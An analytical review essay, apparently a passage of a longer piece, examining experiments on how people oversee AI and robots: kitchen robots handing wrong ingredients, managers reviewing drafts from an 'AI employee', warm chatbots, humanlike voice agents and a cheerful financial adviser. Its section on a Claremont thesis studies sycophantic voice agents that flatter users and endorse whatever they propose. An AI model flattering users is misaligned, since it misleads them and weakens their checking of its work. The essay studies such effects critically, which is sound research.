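*What If It Is Wrong* (Karli, Cao and Huang, 2023), the experiment that bears most directly on oversight, tested whether people in a pretend kitchen would use the wrong ingredient when a robot arm handed it to them. Unlike the people in Manitoba, these participants could check the robot's work against the recipe, which was shown on a screen next to the arm.

Thirty-nine people each followed two recipes with the robot. About half had a supervisor robot, which talked them through the recipe step by step and handed them each ingredient when it was time. The others had a subordinate robot, which told them it was "still learning how to guide people" and would need supervision. It gave no instructions and waited for them to ask for each ingredient by saying "Please give me a" and its name. The robot spoke in the same female voice to everyone, so its presented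 gender can't explain the differences between the groups.

Once in each recipe, the robot handed people the wrong ingredient, giving them a mushroom instead of sausage in one and a courgette instead of spinach in the other. The researchers counted it as improper compliance if someone chopped the wrong ingredient or put it in the pot.

People with the supervisor robot used the wrong ingredient in 9 of 30 trials, while people with the subordinate robot never did in 35 trials. The 30% rate understates the effect, because those 9 trials involved 9 different people. Only 15 people with a supervisor robot were in the analysis, so 60% of them used the wrong ingredient at some point.

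Four of the nine hadn't noticed the error. They said the courgette and spinach looked alike, or that they "just weren't thinking about it too much". The other five had noticed and said so aloud. One asked "what if it is wrong?", checked the recipe and put the mushroom in the pot.

A clearer display or a reminder to check might have been enough for the four people who missed the error. The five who noticed it already knew the robot made mistakes, so a warning would have told them nothing new. They needed a reason to act on their own judgment, or an easier way to do so.

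When people reacted to an error, they were also much more likely to speak up if the robot was the supervisor. Of the 19 reactions to the supervisor robot's errors, 12 were verbal, compared with 2 of 28 for the subordinate robot. Yet the supervisor robot was also the one whose mistaken instructions people followed when cooking, so, as in Manitoba, they objected and then complied. If a company measured oversight by how often staff voice doubts about an AI's work, the supervisor robot would look like the safer design.

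### Was it the rank?

Karli and colleagues excluded five people from the main analysis because they hadn't perceived the supervisor robot as having authority. This makes sense for a study of perceived authority, but it can exaggerate the effect of giving a robot that role, because some employees in a real workplace would also ignore an AI's job title. The researchers also excluded one person who hadn't registered any error, and the trial counts imply that this person was in the subordinate robot condition.

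The result holds even under the least favourable assumptions about these six people, which are that none of the five used a wrong ingredient and the sixth did. In that case, 9 of 20 people with the supervisor robot and 1 of 19 with the subordinate one would have used a wrong ingredient, a difference still unlikely to arise by chance (p is about 0.008).

A more serious problem is that the two robots differed in much more than rank. The researchers acknowledge that the supervisor came across as an expert and the subordinate as a learner, so people may have assumed the supervisor was right and deferred to its apparent expertise rather than its position.

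The procedure may matter even more. Someone who has just said "Please give me a sausage" expects one and will notice a mushroom. The people with the supervisor robot didn't have to say what they expected before receiving the next item. They also had no set phrase for requesting an item, and the right ingredient was out of reach on the robot's table. Some of the five who noticed the error may have used the mushroom because they saw no obvious way to send it back.

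If that is the explanation, calling an AI a subordinate wouldn't by itself reproduce the result, but asking users to state what they expect before they see the AI's output might, whatever the AI's title. An experiment could separate the effect of rank from the effect of stating expectations by having people request ingredients from a robot called the head chef and receive them unasked from one called the trainee. Adding a robot peer, as Hinds and colleagues did in their earlier experiment, would also show whether high rank makes people less careful or low rank makes them more careful.

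The stakes were also low, since the stove was make-believe and nobody had to eat the result. People might be less willing to comply when cooking a real meal for a guest with an allergy.

### "Oops. I think I made a mistake"

In the first recipe, the robot replaced the wrong ingredient without mentioning its error. In the second, it said "Oops. I think I made a mistake" three seconds after the error. It then either promised to do better or explained that its vision system sometimes confuses foods of the same colour.

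Of the 15 people with the supervisor robot, 8 used the wrong ingredient in the first recipe, before the robot had ever admitted an error, and only one did in the second. Karli and colleagues conclude that promptly admitting a mistake may be an effective way to keep people from going along with it. They saw several participants hesitate over the wrong ingredient until the robot spoke, and nobody used it after that.

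That is plausible, but the recipe with the admission always came second. By then participants had seen the robot make an error and had been asked in a questionnaire whether it had made any. Both would make people more alert. To measure how much the admission itself helped, the researchers would have needed a group whose robot stayed silent both times.

People may follow a robot into a new mistake even after it has admitted earlier ones. The Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) reports that in a virtual reality experiment led by UC Merced, nearly three out of five people followed a robot into mortal danger in a burning building, even though they had watched it lose its way and admit mistakes. The robot's admission in the kitchen was about the object in the participant's hand, whereas people in the fire had only a general reason for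 doubt and had to decide whether the robot was wrong this time. Fire and time pressure may also have made them more willing to follow anyone who seemed to know the way.

An AI can promptly admit an error only if it detects it, and it doesn't detect many of the mistakes that need human oversight. For example, an assistant that wrongly gives a notice period as thirty days won't correct itself seconds later if it hasn't detected the mistake.

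The admissions also made people trust the robot more, even though it had just made its second mistake. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust in the supervisor robot rose by about 10 points between the two recipes, and trust in the subordinate by about 4. Promises raised trust by about 9 points and explanations by between 4 and 5. But explanations were more useful for checking the robot's work, because people could learn from them which foods to look at closely. Promises gave no information about when the robot might fail. One participant said that a promise would only work the "first few times".

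Trust ratings also did not reflect the difference in behaviour. During the first recipe, more than half of the people with the supervisor robot used the wrong ingredient, and nobody with the subordinate robot did. Average trust after that recipe was 63 for the supervisor and 58 for the subordinate, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Reasons to resist

People may resist an AI boss because they think having one would lower their status. In *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024) ran five preregistered studies on how people see workers managed by an algorithm. In the first, 229 full-time workers imagined that an AI had replaced their human boss, and they expected to have less status in other people's eyes as a result.

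The later studies looked at why. People assume that algorithms can only manage simple work, so they infer that anyone with an algorithm for a boss has a simple job. In another study, people who expected a job under an algorithm to lower their status also expected to feel worse about taking it. In the last study, people received instructions, feedback and money for a brainstorming task from a real AI manager built on GPT-3, and they still inferred lower status.

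This gives workers a motive to resist an AI boss even when its instructions are good, and it might help explain why people in the Polish experiment worked less under the robot. But Jago and colleagues studied status and feelings, not obedience. Losing status could also make workers more obedient. In the research on power and advice, people who felt more powerful took less advice, so workers who feel demoted by an AI boss might become less sure of themselves and quicker to accept what it says. GPT-3 is also very old by now, and people may have become less inclined to assume that an AI can only manage simple work.

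Outside the laboratory, people's resistance to an automated system can improve it as well as obstruct it. *The rise of the bot boss* (Hill, 2026) describes research on ClueBot, a program that Wikipedia introduced in 2010 to remove vandalism automatically. It caught about 70% of the edits that people identified as vandalism, but it could also undo editors' legitimate changes. Researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders about whether to approve it.

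Editors couldn't change ClueBot themselves, so they complained to its developers, who refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Over time, its error rate fell. Unlike the people in the kitchen, these editors knew their own work well, had weeks to make their case and could appeal to someone above the bot. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much each advantage mattered, but the case suggests that people can hold a machine with real authority to account if they have somewhere to take their objections.

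## Do people check an AI more closely when it is presented as their subordinate?

Two experiments, one with students and one with managers, give little support to the idea that people check an AI more carefully when it ranks below them. In the experiment with managers, some people even checked less well when the AI was called their employee. The pretend kitchen experiment could suggest that people check a subordinate more carefully, because nobody cooked with a wrong ingredient from the subordinate robot, but it was smaller than the other two.

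### Collecting parts with Chip

In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004), 292 students collected parts for an imaginary maker of remote-control devices. Each student worked with a partner called Chip, who was either a man, a robot with a face, hair and a baseball cap, or the same robot in a silver box. The written instructions described Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor.

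The experiment varied Chip's rank only by changing the label. One man played the human Chip and secretly operated and spoke for both robots. He used the same script each time and did not know which rank the student had read. This experiment is therefore a cleaner test of rank than the kitchen experiment, where the supervisor robot also behaved like an expert.

The student read items from a list, Chip said which drawer held them, and the student put them in a bin on Chip's tray. The researchers planted five problems that the instructions didn't cover. In one, the list called for twelve bright green connectors but the drawer had only eleven. One student asked the robot whether a dark green one would do, and it said yes. In another, Chip seemed to misunderstand and sent the student to the wrong drawer.

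The researchers measured reliance by checking on video whether students consulted Chip about these problems when Chip had better information. Afterwards, students rated how responsible they had felt for the task and how much credit and blame Chip deserved. The table shows the averages for the two robots combined.

| Robot's rank | Reliance (out of 5) | Own responsibility (out of 7) | Credit to robot (out of 7) | Blame on robot (out of 7) |
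|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | 4.51 | 4.94 | 4.47 | 3.13 |
| Peer | 4.60 | 4.80 | 4.39 | 3.07 |
| Supervisor | 4.41 | 4.74 | 4.08 | 3.83 |

Students relied on the robot about equally whatever its rank, and they felt only slightly more responsible when it was a subordinate. Neither difference between the supervisor and the other ranks was statistically significant (p = 0.29 and 0.42). But students gave the supervisor robot less credit and clearly more blame. Hinds and colleagues compare this to the *Dilbert* cartoons, in which the boss is incompetent and gets blamed for everything. The supervisor robot had no chance to show any particular skill, which probably contributed.

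The result for reliance is weak evidence that rank doesn't matter. Nearly everyone consulted Chip nearly every time, so there was little room for a difference. The human Chip's rank made hardly any difference either (4.69 as a subordinate or supervisor, 4.81 as a peer), so a one-word label may have been too weak to affect this measure. The researchers scored only whether students consulted Chip when Chip knew better, so a low score meant underreliance, and the measure doesn't show who would have caught Chip's mistakes.

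The robot's appearance had a clearer effect on responsibility. Students felt more responsible with the silver box (5.02) than with the robot in the baseball cap (4.64), and most responsible when the silver box was their subordinate (5.24). Hinds and colleagues had predicted this because they expected people to treat a machine-like subordinate as a tool, which can't take responsibility. With the human-like robot as subordinate, the average was 4.62, almost the same as with a human subordinate (4.65).

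The researchers compared the machine-like subordinate with the other five robot conditions combined, so some of the difference comes from appearance alone. Students felt more responsible with the machine-like robot than with the human-like one at every rank. Still, "subordinate" seems to have meant something different to students when the robot looked like a person.

### Five documents from ALEX-3

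Companies now give software a similar human appearance by listing it as staff. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented AI named Heath Ledger, which has a job title in a finance department and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to orders and recommends whether to pay them, but a human manager must approve each payment.

The researchers, from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Thirty-one percent said their organisation's leaders describe AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said AI agents appear on their organisation or workflow charts. The managers were recruited from a paid network of experts and most had graduate degrees, so these figures may not hold for managers in general.

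About a week later, 857 of these managers did an experiment, and the researchers analysed 813 after excluding 44 who failed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets and HR managers reviewed job descriptions. The documents were the same for everyone in a field, but the researchers randomly varied the account of where they came from:

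- **AI tool:** the manager had used an AI tool to draft them.
- **AI employee:** "ALEX-3", an AI that reported to the manager and appeared on the department's organisation chart, had drafted them.
- **Human employee:** Alex, a person who also reported to the manager and appeared on the chart, had drafted them.

The March 2026 draft dates the experiment to January 2025, which is almost certainly a misprint. The study's public registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists the dates as 9 to 16 January 2026, and the university's ethics board did not approve the experiment until December 2025.

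Across all 813 managers, the stated source of the drafts had no significant effect on how well the managers reviewed them. Those in the tool group caught about 41% of the errors, and the other two groups did almost exactly as well, so all three groups missed most of the errors. These averages don't show that only the human employee's work got careful scrutiny, which is what HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* suggests.

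### Scoring a review

The main measure of review quality is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors) and recall (the share of real errors that the manager flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of which contain errors. Precision is 7/10, or 0.70, and recall is 7/20, or 0.35. The F1 score is 2 × 0.70 × 0.35 / 1.05, or about 0.47. Flagging every line would raise recall to 1 but sharply lower precision, and flagging only the most obvious error would raise precision to 1 but lower recall to 1/20, so F1 would be low in both cases.

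If another manager also flags 10 passages but only 6 are wrong, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.30 and F1 is 0.40. One more missed error and one more false alarm have lowered F1 by 0.07.

That is also the size of the main effect Wiles and colleagues report. The effect appeared only among managers whose firms list AI agents on their organization charts. The table shows the averages for the AI tool and how much they changed when the drafts came from ALEX-3.

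| Measure | AI on firm's chart: tool | Change with ALEX-3 | Other firms: tool | Change with ALEX-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | −0.069 | 0.49 | +0.015 |
| Recall | 0.37 | −0.071 | 0.42 | +0.015 |
| Precision | 0.70 | −0.077 | 0.71 | −0.012 |
| Asked for another review, at a risk | 50% | +22 points | 45% | −3 points |
| Responsibility: the manager | 51% | −9 points | 62% | +1 point |
| Responsibility: the AI | 19% | +8 points | 12% | +2 points |

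Because precision and recall both fell, the managers seem to have become worse at telling errors from correct text. If they had only become more lenient, they would have flagged fewer passages and probably dropped the doubtful ones first, so their recall would have fallen while their precision held steady or rose. The fall in precision is less certain than the fall in recall, though, and could be chance.

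The framing also had no significant effect on how confident managers felt about signing off the documents, either in this group or elsewhere.

### Passing it on

Managers earned tickets in the experiment, and asking for a second reviewer was a bet. Those who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Those who didn't ask kept what they had. The researchers added this rule because almost everyone asked when no tickets were at stake (98% of the tool group at firms without AI on the chart).

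In Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, describes the extra requests as passing the buck, which makes work for someone else. Emma Wiles similarly told HCAMag that managers were "kicking it down the road".

But under these rules, asking for someone else to look at the work was usually the right decision. Managers at firms with AI on the chart caught 37% of the errors on average even with the tool, so most of them probably stood to gain tickets by asking. Wiles and colleagues also measured whether each manager's decision fitted their performance. They estimate that the share of well-judged decisions in this group was about 17 points higher with ALEX-3 than with the tool, even though managers checked ALEX-3's work less well.

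Whether this harms a firm depends on the second reviewer. Suppose that person catches 37% of the remaining errors, and that managers ask for help equally often whether they did well or badly. With the tool, the manager catches 37% of errors and sends half of the documents to a second reviewer, who brings the total to about 49%. With ALEX-3, the manager catches 30% and sends on 72% of the documents, which also brings the total to about 49%. The firm gets the same quality but pays for 44% more second reviews. If the second reviewer also sees ALEX-3 as an employee and catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total drops to about 45%.

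These assumptions are invented, and the experiment had no second reviewer. In a real firm, second reviewers may also check less carefully because they know someone has already looked.

### How solid is the result?

The draft doesn't give the number of managers behind these figures. If 23% of the 813 managers came from firms with AI on the chart, that group had about 190 people, or just over 60 for each version of the story. Only 713 managers have F1 scores, which would leave about 55 per version.

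Based on the standard errors in the draft, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in F1 runs from almost zero to about 0.14. The evidence for an increase in requests for review is stronger, with an interval of roughly 8 to 36 points. The draft's charts use 90% intervals, which are narrower and make the effects look more certain.

The F1 result also depends on the regression's assumption that working at a firm with AI on the chart makes the same difference to people reviewing a tool's drafts as to people reviewing a human's. Other estimates in the draft suggest that it might not. In a rough reconstruction without this assumption, the gap between ALEX-3 and the tool shrinks to about 0.06, and the interval includes zero. The increase in requests stays at around 20 points and is still unlikely to be due to chance.

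The comparison with the human employee, which Wiles and colleagues present as further support, adds no independent evidence. It uses the same regression with a different reference group, and produces the same estimate (−0.084) for how much more the AI employee label lowered F1 at firms with AI on the chart than at others.

This subgroup result is more credible if the team chose the group in advance. Readers can't confirm that, because the public part of the registration doesn't mention organisation charts and the detailed analysis plan isn't public. It is mildly reassuring that the team asked about charts in the first survey, before anyone had reviewed ALEX-3's work, and that it has a reason to expect a difference, since managers who have never seen an AI on a chart may treat the idea as a gimmick.

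### Who works at these firms?

Managers weren't randomly assigned to firms with AI on the chart, and those firms differ from others. Thirty-one percent of them have more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of other firms. Their managers are more likely to be in the lowest of the survey's three ranks (43% against 30%) and to use generative AI at least weekly (85% against 77%).

These differences can't account for the effect of the ALEX-3 story, because the researchers assigned the stories at random within both kinds of firm. But they make it hard to say why the story mattered in only one kind. The chart itself may have made an AI employee seem real, as Wiles and colleagues believe, or it may reflect something else about the firm or its managers.

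They reply with robustness checks. If enthusiasm for AI were the real cause, for example, people who use AI every day should also have reviewed ALEX-3's work less well, but they didn't. Managers in the technology industry or at firms with more than 1,000 employees didn't either. The story moved less responsibility onto the AI at these larger firms than at smaller ones, so firm size is an unlikely explanation.

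The checks are useful, but they test each alternative explanation separately and don't cover the manager's rank, even though junior managers may be more used to sending work upward. They also can't account for differences that nobody measured. For example, firms that list AI on the org chart may already have a second reviewer for everything an agent produces, so their managers may have asked for one out of habit.

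In the survey, managers who reported AI on the chart were more likely to say that their own boss encourages using AI (71% against 53%), but also twice as likely to say that their organisation discourages it (18% against 9%). Both can be true in a large company. But some of these managers may just have ticked "yes" more readily, so their firms may have no AI on the chart.

### Sixteen percent or eighteen?

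Press reports differ on the size of the main effect. The 16% in the March draft is the fall in F1 (0.069 divided by 0.44), although the abstract describes it as a reduction in "error catching". The share of errors caught is recall, which fell by 19% (0.071 divided by 0.37).

The 18% figure comes from an article that members of the BCG team published in *Harvard Business Review* in May. BCG's summary, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), reports that managers found 18% fewer errors but does not explain how this was calculated or which managers it covers. O'Donnell's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) repeats the figure as though it applied to everyone in the study.

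The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026) gave 16% in April, and HCAMag reports the same figure from a July version of the paper, which has the new subtitle *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. The 18% is therefore not a correction of the 16%. The best summary is that recall fell by about 7 percentage points, from 37% to 30%, among managers at firms with AI on the organization chart, and didn't fall among managers at other firms.

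In the March draft, the experiment had no effect on worries about job security. In the survey, people at firms whose leaders talk about AI as a teammate worried more about losing their jobs and trusted their company's use of AI less, but this is a correlation and may have other causes. Some reports also mix up the experiment and the survey. Rogelberg, for example, writes that people in the experiment's AI employee group had these greater worries and lower trust.

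Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, describes the 16% as less intensive monitoring by managers. But F1 doesn't measure effort, since a manager could read every line of a budget and still miss the errors.

### Whose mistake is it?

The AI tool and ALEX-3 both ranked below the manager, so this experiment can't show what happens when an AI's rank changes. It compared two kinds of subordinate, an instrument whose mistakes belong to the person using it and a junior colleague who can take some of the blame.

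Wiles explained the difference to HCAMag using the example of a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in one normally think they made it themselves, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe that Steve made it. One manager told the researchers that when something goes wrong, people already ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake.

According to Wiles and colleagues, this affects checking because people work harder on a judgment they expect to answer for. They also borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to approve something, and real authority, effective control over it. A manager who signs whatever ALEX-3 drafts has only formal authority.

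The results with human Alex partly fit this explanation. At firms with AI on the chart, managers took about 6 points more responsibility for Alex's drafts than for the tool's, and their F1 score was about 0.05 higher, though both estimates are imprecise. At other firms, managers took about 6 points less responsibility for Alex's drafts than for the tool's, but reviewed them about as well.

Correcting a person may also seem more worthwhile than correcting software, and a manager who plans to go through a draft with its author has a reason to find the errors. Across the experiment, managers were about 8 points more willing to give feedback or coaching when the drafts came from human Alex than when they came from the tool. For ALEX-3, the increase was under 3 points and could easily be chance. ALEX-3 may have combined the drawbacks of a colleague and a tool, since managers could blame it like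 a colleague but didn't see much point in teaching it.

It is hard to tell whether feeling less responsible caused the worse reviews, because managers divided up the responsibility after they had reviewed the documents. Some may have done a poor job and then decided that it was mostly ALEX-3's fault.

The stories also differed in how long the AI had been in use. The finance managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. People reasonably check a new tool more carefully than an established colleague. That can't easily explain why only some firms showed an effect, but managers who already work with AI agents may have paid more attention to it.

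Other people may still hold a manager responsible even when the manager feels less so. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that pairing an employee with an AI can make the employee seem like the main person to blame when a decision causes harm. Even in Wiles and colleagues' experiment, managers at firms with AI on the org chart assigned themselves about 42% of the responsibility for ALEX-3's drafts and the AI about 27%.

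Suppose ALEX-3 drafts a contract with a notice period of thirty days instead of sixty, and a manager signs it. The manager may see this as ALEX-3's mistake, while the client and the manager's boss see it as the manager's. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) calls a related mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers still answer for outcomes that an AI system partly or fully decides. When the AI only assists, workers make the decision and are responsible for it.

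This may also be why the subordinate robot in the kitchen did so well. Like a tool, it responded only when used, handing over a particular ingredient when someone asked for it. ALEX-3 was also a subordinate, but it had finished the drafts before the manager arrived. Research on power and advice suggests that people who feel powerful discount what others tell them, but a manager who receives a finished document has not already formed an answer to defend.

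A test like the one suggested for the kitchen could show whether managers' checking depends more on the label or on forming their own answer first. Managers would review the same drafts, labelled as the work of either a tool or an employee, and half of each group would write down the key figures they expect before opening the drafts.

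## Does a warm manner make people accept more of an AI's mistakes?

An assistant's tone can affect how carefully people check its answers, whatever its title. If people accept a wrong notice period because Ellie is cheerful, a male voice or a grander title won't help.

Users might accept more of an AI's mistakes when it is friendly, and training an AI to be friendly might also cause it to make more mistakes.

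### "Amazing question!"

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer. Three of the six answers were right, and the researchers randomised which three. On the plant question, some people saw the correct answer, Colombia, and others saw Venezuela.

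The researchers randomly gave each person a neutral or a warm chatbot. They generated the neutral answers first and had the warm chatbot rewrite them, so the facts stayed the same. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

People could question the chatbot, click a web search button or consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. This setup is closer to ordinary use than most experiments on AI advice, in which people have no way to check the advice.

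The table shows the estimated effect of the warm chatbot compared with the neutral one, in log odds. Zero means no effect.

| Outcome | Chatbot wrong | Chatbot right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person chose the chatbot's answer | 0.72 (p = 0.030) | 0.66 (p = 0.057) | 0.47 (p = 0.077) |
| Person chose the correct answer | −0.29 (p = 0.347) | 0.66 (p = 0.057) | 0.18 (p = 0.225) |

When the chatbot was wrong, warmth multiplied the odds of agreeing with it by about 2.05 (e^0.72, which converts the log-odds figure of 0.72 into a ratio of odds). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.9, so the true effect could be very small or very large.

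### More agreement, right or wrong

The simplest reading of Yazan and colleagues' results is that people agreed more with the warm chatbot in general, whether its answers were correct or incorrect. Their summary emphasises the increase in agreement with incorrect answers, but the estimate for correct answers was nearly as large. The two estimates differed by only 0.06, with standard errors of about 0.33 and 0.35. One p-value fell just below 0.05 and the other just above it, which doesn't mean that the two effects differ.

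If so, warmth has the opposite effect to indiscriminate doubt, making people accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Whether it does harm again depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose someone would accept 70% of a neutral chatbot's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With a warm chatbot, the two estimates imply that these figures would rise to about 82% and 58%. If the AI is right on 80 questions out of 100, they would accept nine to ten more right answers and three to four more wrong ones. If it is right on only 50, they would accept about six more right answers and nine more wrong ones.

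The effect on accuracy also looks milder than the doubled odds. Over all six questions, people with the warm chatbot did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. When the chatbot was wrong, they did slightly worse, which could also be chance. Each question had four options, so some people who chose the warm chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. But this is weak reassurance, because the interval for accuracy when the chatbot was wrong runs from a cut of more than half in the odds of a correct answer to an increase of about a third.

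Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked the AI's answers. Checking was mostly a matter of habit, since 82 people opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 didn't open any. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open a website.

People also rated the "neutral" chatbot as fairly warm, giving it an average of 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one. A bigger difference in warmth might have had a bigger effect.

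Another problem is that the analysis adjusted for people's trust in chatbots, which the researchers measured after the task. If the warm chatbot increased trust and trust increased agreement, the adjustment would remove part of the effect of the warm manner. It could also distort the estimate in other ways. An analysis that didn't adjust for anything people reported after seeing the chatbot's answers would be easier to interpret.

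Yazan and colleagues suspect that warmth influences people without their noticing, especially when sources conflict and people are unsure. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of those saw it as a reason not to.

*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden, provides a little support for the idea about unsure users. In the experiment, 108 people judged four moral dilemmas, read a chatbot's advice and could then revise their judgments. The chatbot's warmth had no significant effect overall on how much weight people gave the advice, but people who started out unsure moved further toward the warm chatbot's advice than toward the neutral one's. The result for unsure users came from an exploratory analysis, however. Participants also hardly noticed any difference in warmth between the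 chatbots, so the overall null result is uninformative and the result for unsure users is hard to explain.

### Better liked, less followed

By contrast, in four experimental studies at Georgia Tech, people liked a much more humanlike voice agent better than a simple, robotic-sounding one but generally went along with it less (Scott-Sharoni, 2025, *Challenging the Benefit of Anthropomorphism on Human-AI Collaboration with AI Voice Agents*).

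In the first study, people answered trivia questions, received the agent's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more humanlike they found the agent, the less they changed their answers. This is a correlation, so the causation could be reversed. Catching the agent making a mistake, for example, might have made it seem more human.

In the second study, people faced moral choices, such as what to do when a restaurant has undercharged you. They conformed less to the humanlike agent than to the robotic one, whether or not the agent behaved morally. In the third, a Prisoner's Dilemma, people became less cooperative with the humanlike agent over time and retaliated against it even when this lowered their own score, while their cooperation with the robotic agent stayed steady.

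The last study put people in a simulated self-driving car, where ignoring an instruction could be dangerous. Its results were less clear. Compliance depended on the agent, the car's driving style and the situation, and according to Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025), people didn't consistently obey either agent. The article still recommends robotic agents over relatable ones when safety and compliance matter, based mainly on the earlier studies, which used trivia, moral dilemmas and a game.

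Scott-Sharoni explains the pattern partly by automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. A humanlike voice may make an agent seem less like a machine and therefore less objective. She also suggests that people expect better social behaviour from a humanlike agent and react more strongly when it disappoints them, which would fit the retaliation in the game.

Even if people comply less with humanlike agents, they may not oversee them better. The reported results don't separate the agent's right answers from its wrong ones. If people believe a robotic voice because they think machines are objective, they will probably believe its mistakes too.

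### Instructions, voices and first answers

The difference between advice and instructions doesn't fully explain the conflict with Yazan and colleagues' result. The trivia agent only gave advice, as Yazan and colleagues' chatbot did, yet people followed it less when they found it more humanlike. The driving study most clearly involved instructions, and its results were mixed.

Voice is a more plausible explanation, because a natural voice makes an agent seem human from its first word, whereas people can read warm text without forgetting that software wrote it. But the experiments also varied different traits. Scott-Sharoni's agents ranged from robotic to humanlike, while Yazan and colleagues' two chatbots both wrote fluent prose and differed mainly in friendliness, which can vary independently of how human an agent seems.

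It may also matter whether people answer before they see the AI's answer. In the trivia study, people committed to an answer before they received the agent's. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's answer was on the page from the start, so people had no earlier answer of their own, like the managers who were given ALEX-3's finished drafts. Warmth might make people more willing to accept an answer when they don't have one, but do little to make them abandon one they already have.

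To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to keep the questions and the AI's mistakes the same while varying warmth, voice and whether people answer before the AI does. The closest existing work varied two kinds of human-likeness in text.

### Four minutes of small talk

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each person chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Some versions of the chatbot had a human name, an informal style and varying response times. Separately, some versions showed more warmth and empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions.

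Participants then played a trust game for real stakes, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI. The most and least humanlike versions received almost exactly the same number of points (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations). The sample was large enough to rule out differences of 0.2 standard deviations or more between any two versions, including the warm and plain ones.

People rated the version designed to be most humanlike about 0.4 points more humanlike on a five-point scale, and they wrote more to it. But they didn't find it more competent or intelligent. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think this may be why people didn't trust it more.

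Some results varied by country. People in Brazil reported more trust in the humanlike chatbots, while people in Japan reported less trust in the version with a human name and informal style but no added warmth. These differences need further testing before they can be generalized to Brazilians or Japanese people, because the study made many comparisons with about 100 people per version in each country.

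This is the strongest evidence that warmth doesn't always raise trust, but entrusting points to a chatbot is different from accepting its answer. The conversations were also casual, and nobody had to spot a mistake. Even if warmth doesn't lead people to entrust more points to an assistant, it could still lead someone who is unsure about a contract to accept more of its errors.

In an earlier study by the same team, 78% of 1,100 people in ten countries described a GPT-4o chatbot as empathetic, although it was instructed not to claim human characteristics. This result and the ratings of Yazan and colleagues' neutral chatbot suggest that modern chatbots are already warm in their ordinary style, and that most experiments measure the effect of adding a little more warmth.

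### The warm, agreeable woman

*Designed to Please* (Feuer, 2026), a Claremont McKenna College thesis, came closest to testing the obliging female assistant that critics of Siri and Alexa object to. In the experiment, 202 people planned a trip with a male or female voice agent that was either highly sycophantic or not. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, for example by flattering them or endorsing whatever they propose.

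The sycophancy had no significant effect on anything Feuer measured, including warmth, competence and trust, even though the manipulation worked. Participants rated the male agent as warmer than the female one, the reverse of what Feuer expected. Both men and women felt more emotional trust in an agent of their own gender, which was the clearest pattern in the results. Men also rated male agents as warmer and said they had more confidence in them.

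These results don't suggest that people are especially susceptible to flattery from a female assistant. But with about 100 people in each half of the comparison, the study could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.28 standard deviations. Participants also gave ratings and didn't have to accept or reject a wrong answer. Agreeing with the user is also rarely a mistake in holiday planning, since an agent that praises a user's plan to visit Lisbon probably isn't wrong.

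Flattery and warmth may also be less alike than they seem. If sycophancy doesn't make an agent seem warmer, an experiment on flattery can't establish the effects of a kind tone or an apology.

### A cheerful financial adviser

A cheerful AI adviser can give worse financial advice. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, had 31 people try two AI advisers, both built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. One was extroverted, agreeable and not very conscientious, while the other was conscientious and reserved. Participants played an investor described in a short text, discussed four shares with each adviser and ranked the shares.

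The researchers compared these rankings with a financial expert's, using Spearman's correlation. For four shares it is

correlation = 1 − D/10

where D is the sum of the squared differences in position. Identical rankings score 1. If someone swaps the expert's first and second choices, D is 2 and the score is 0.8. If they reverse the whole order, D is 20 and the score is −1. Random rankings average zero.

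People averaged 0.26 with the conscientious adviser and 0.12 with the extroverted one, so neither helped much. But they were more willing to use the extroverted adviser to make a decision (5.46 versus 4.89 out of 7, p = 0.005). Takayanagi and colleagues call this worrying, and it would be if the extroverted adviser's advice was really worse.

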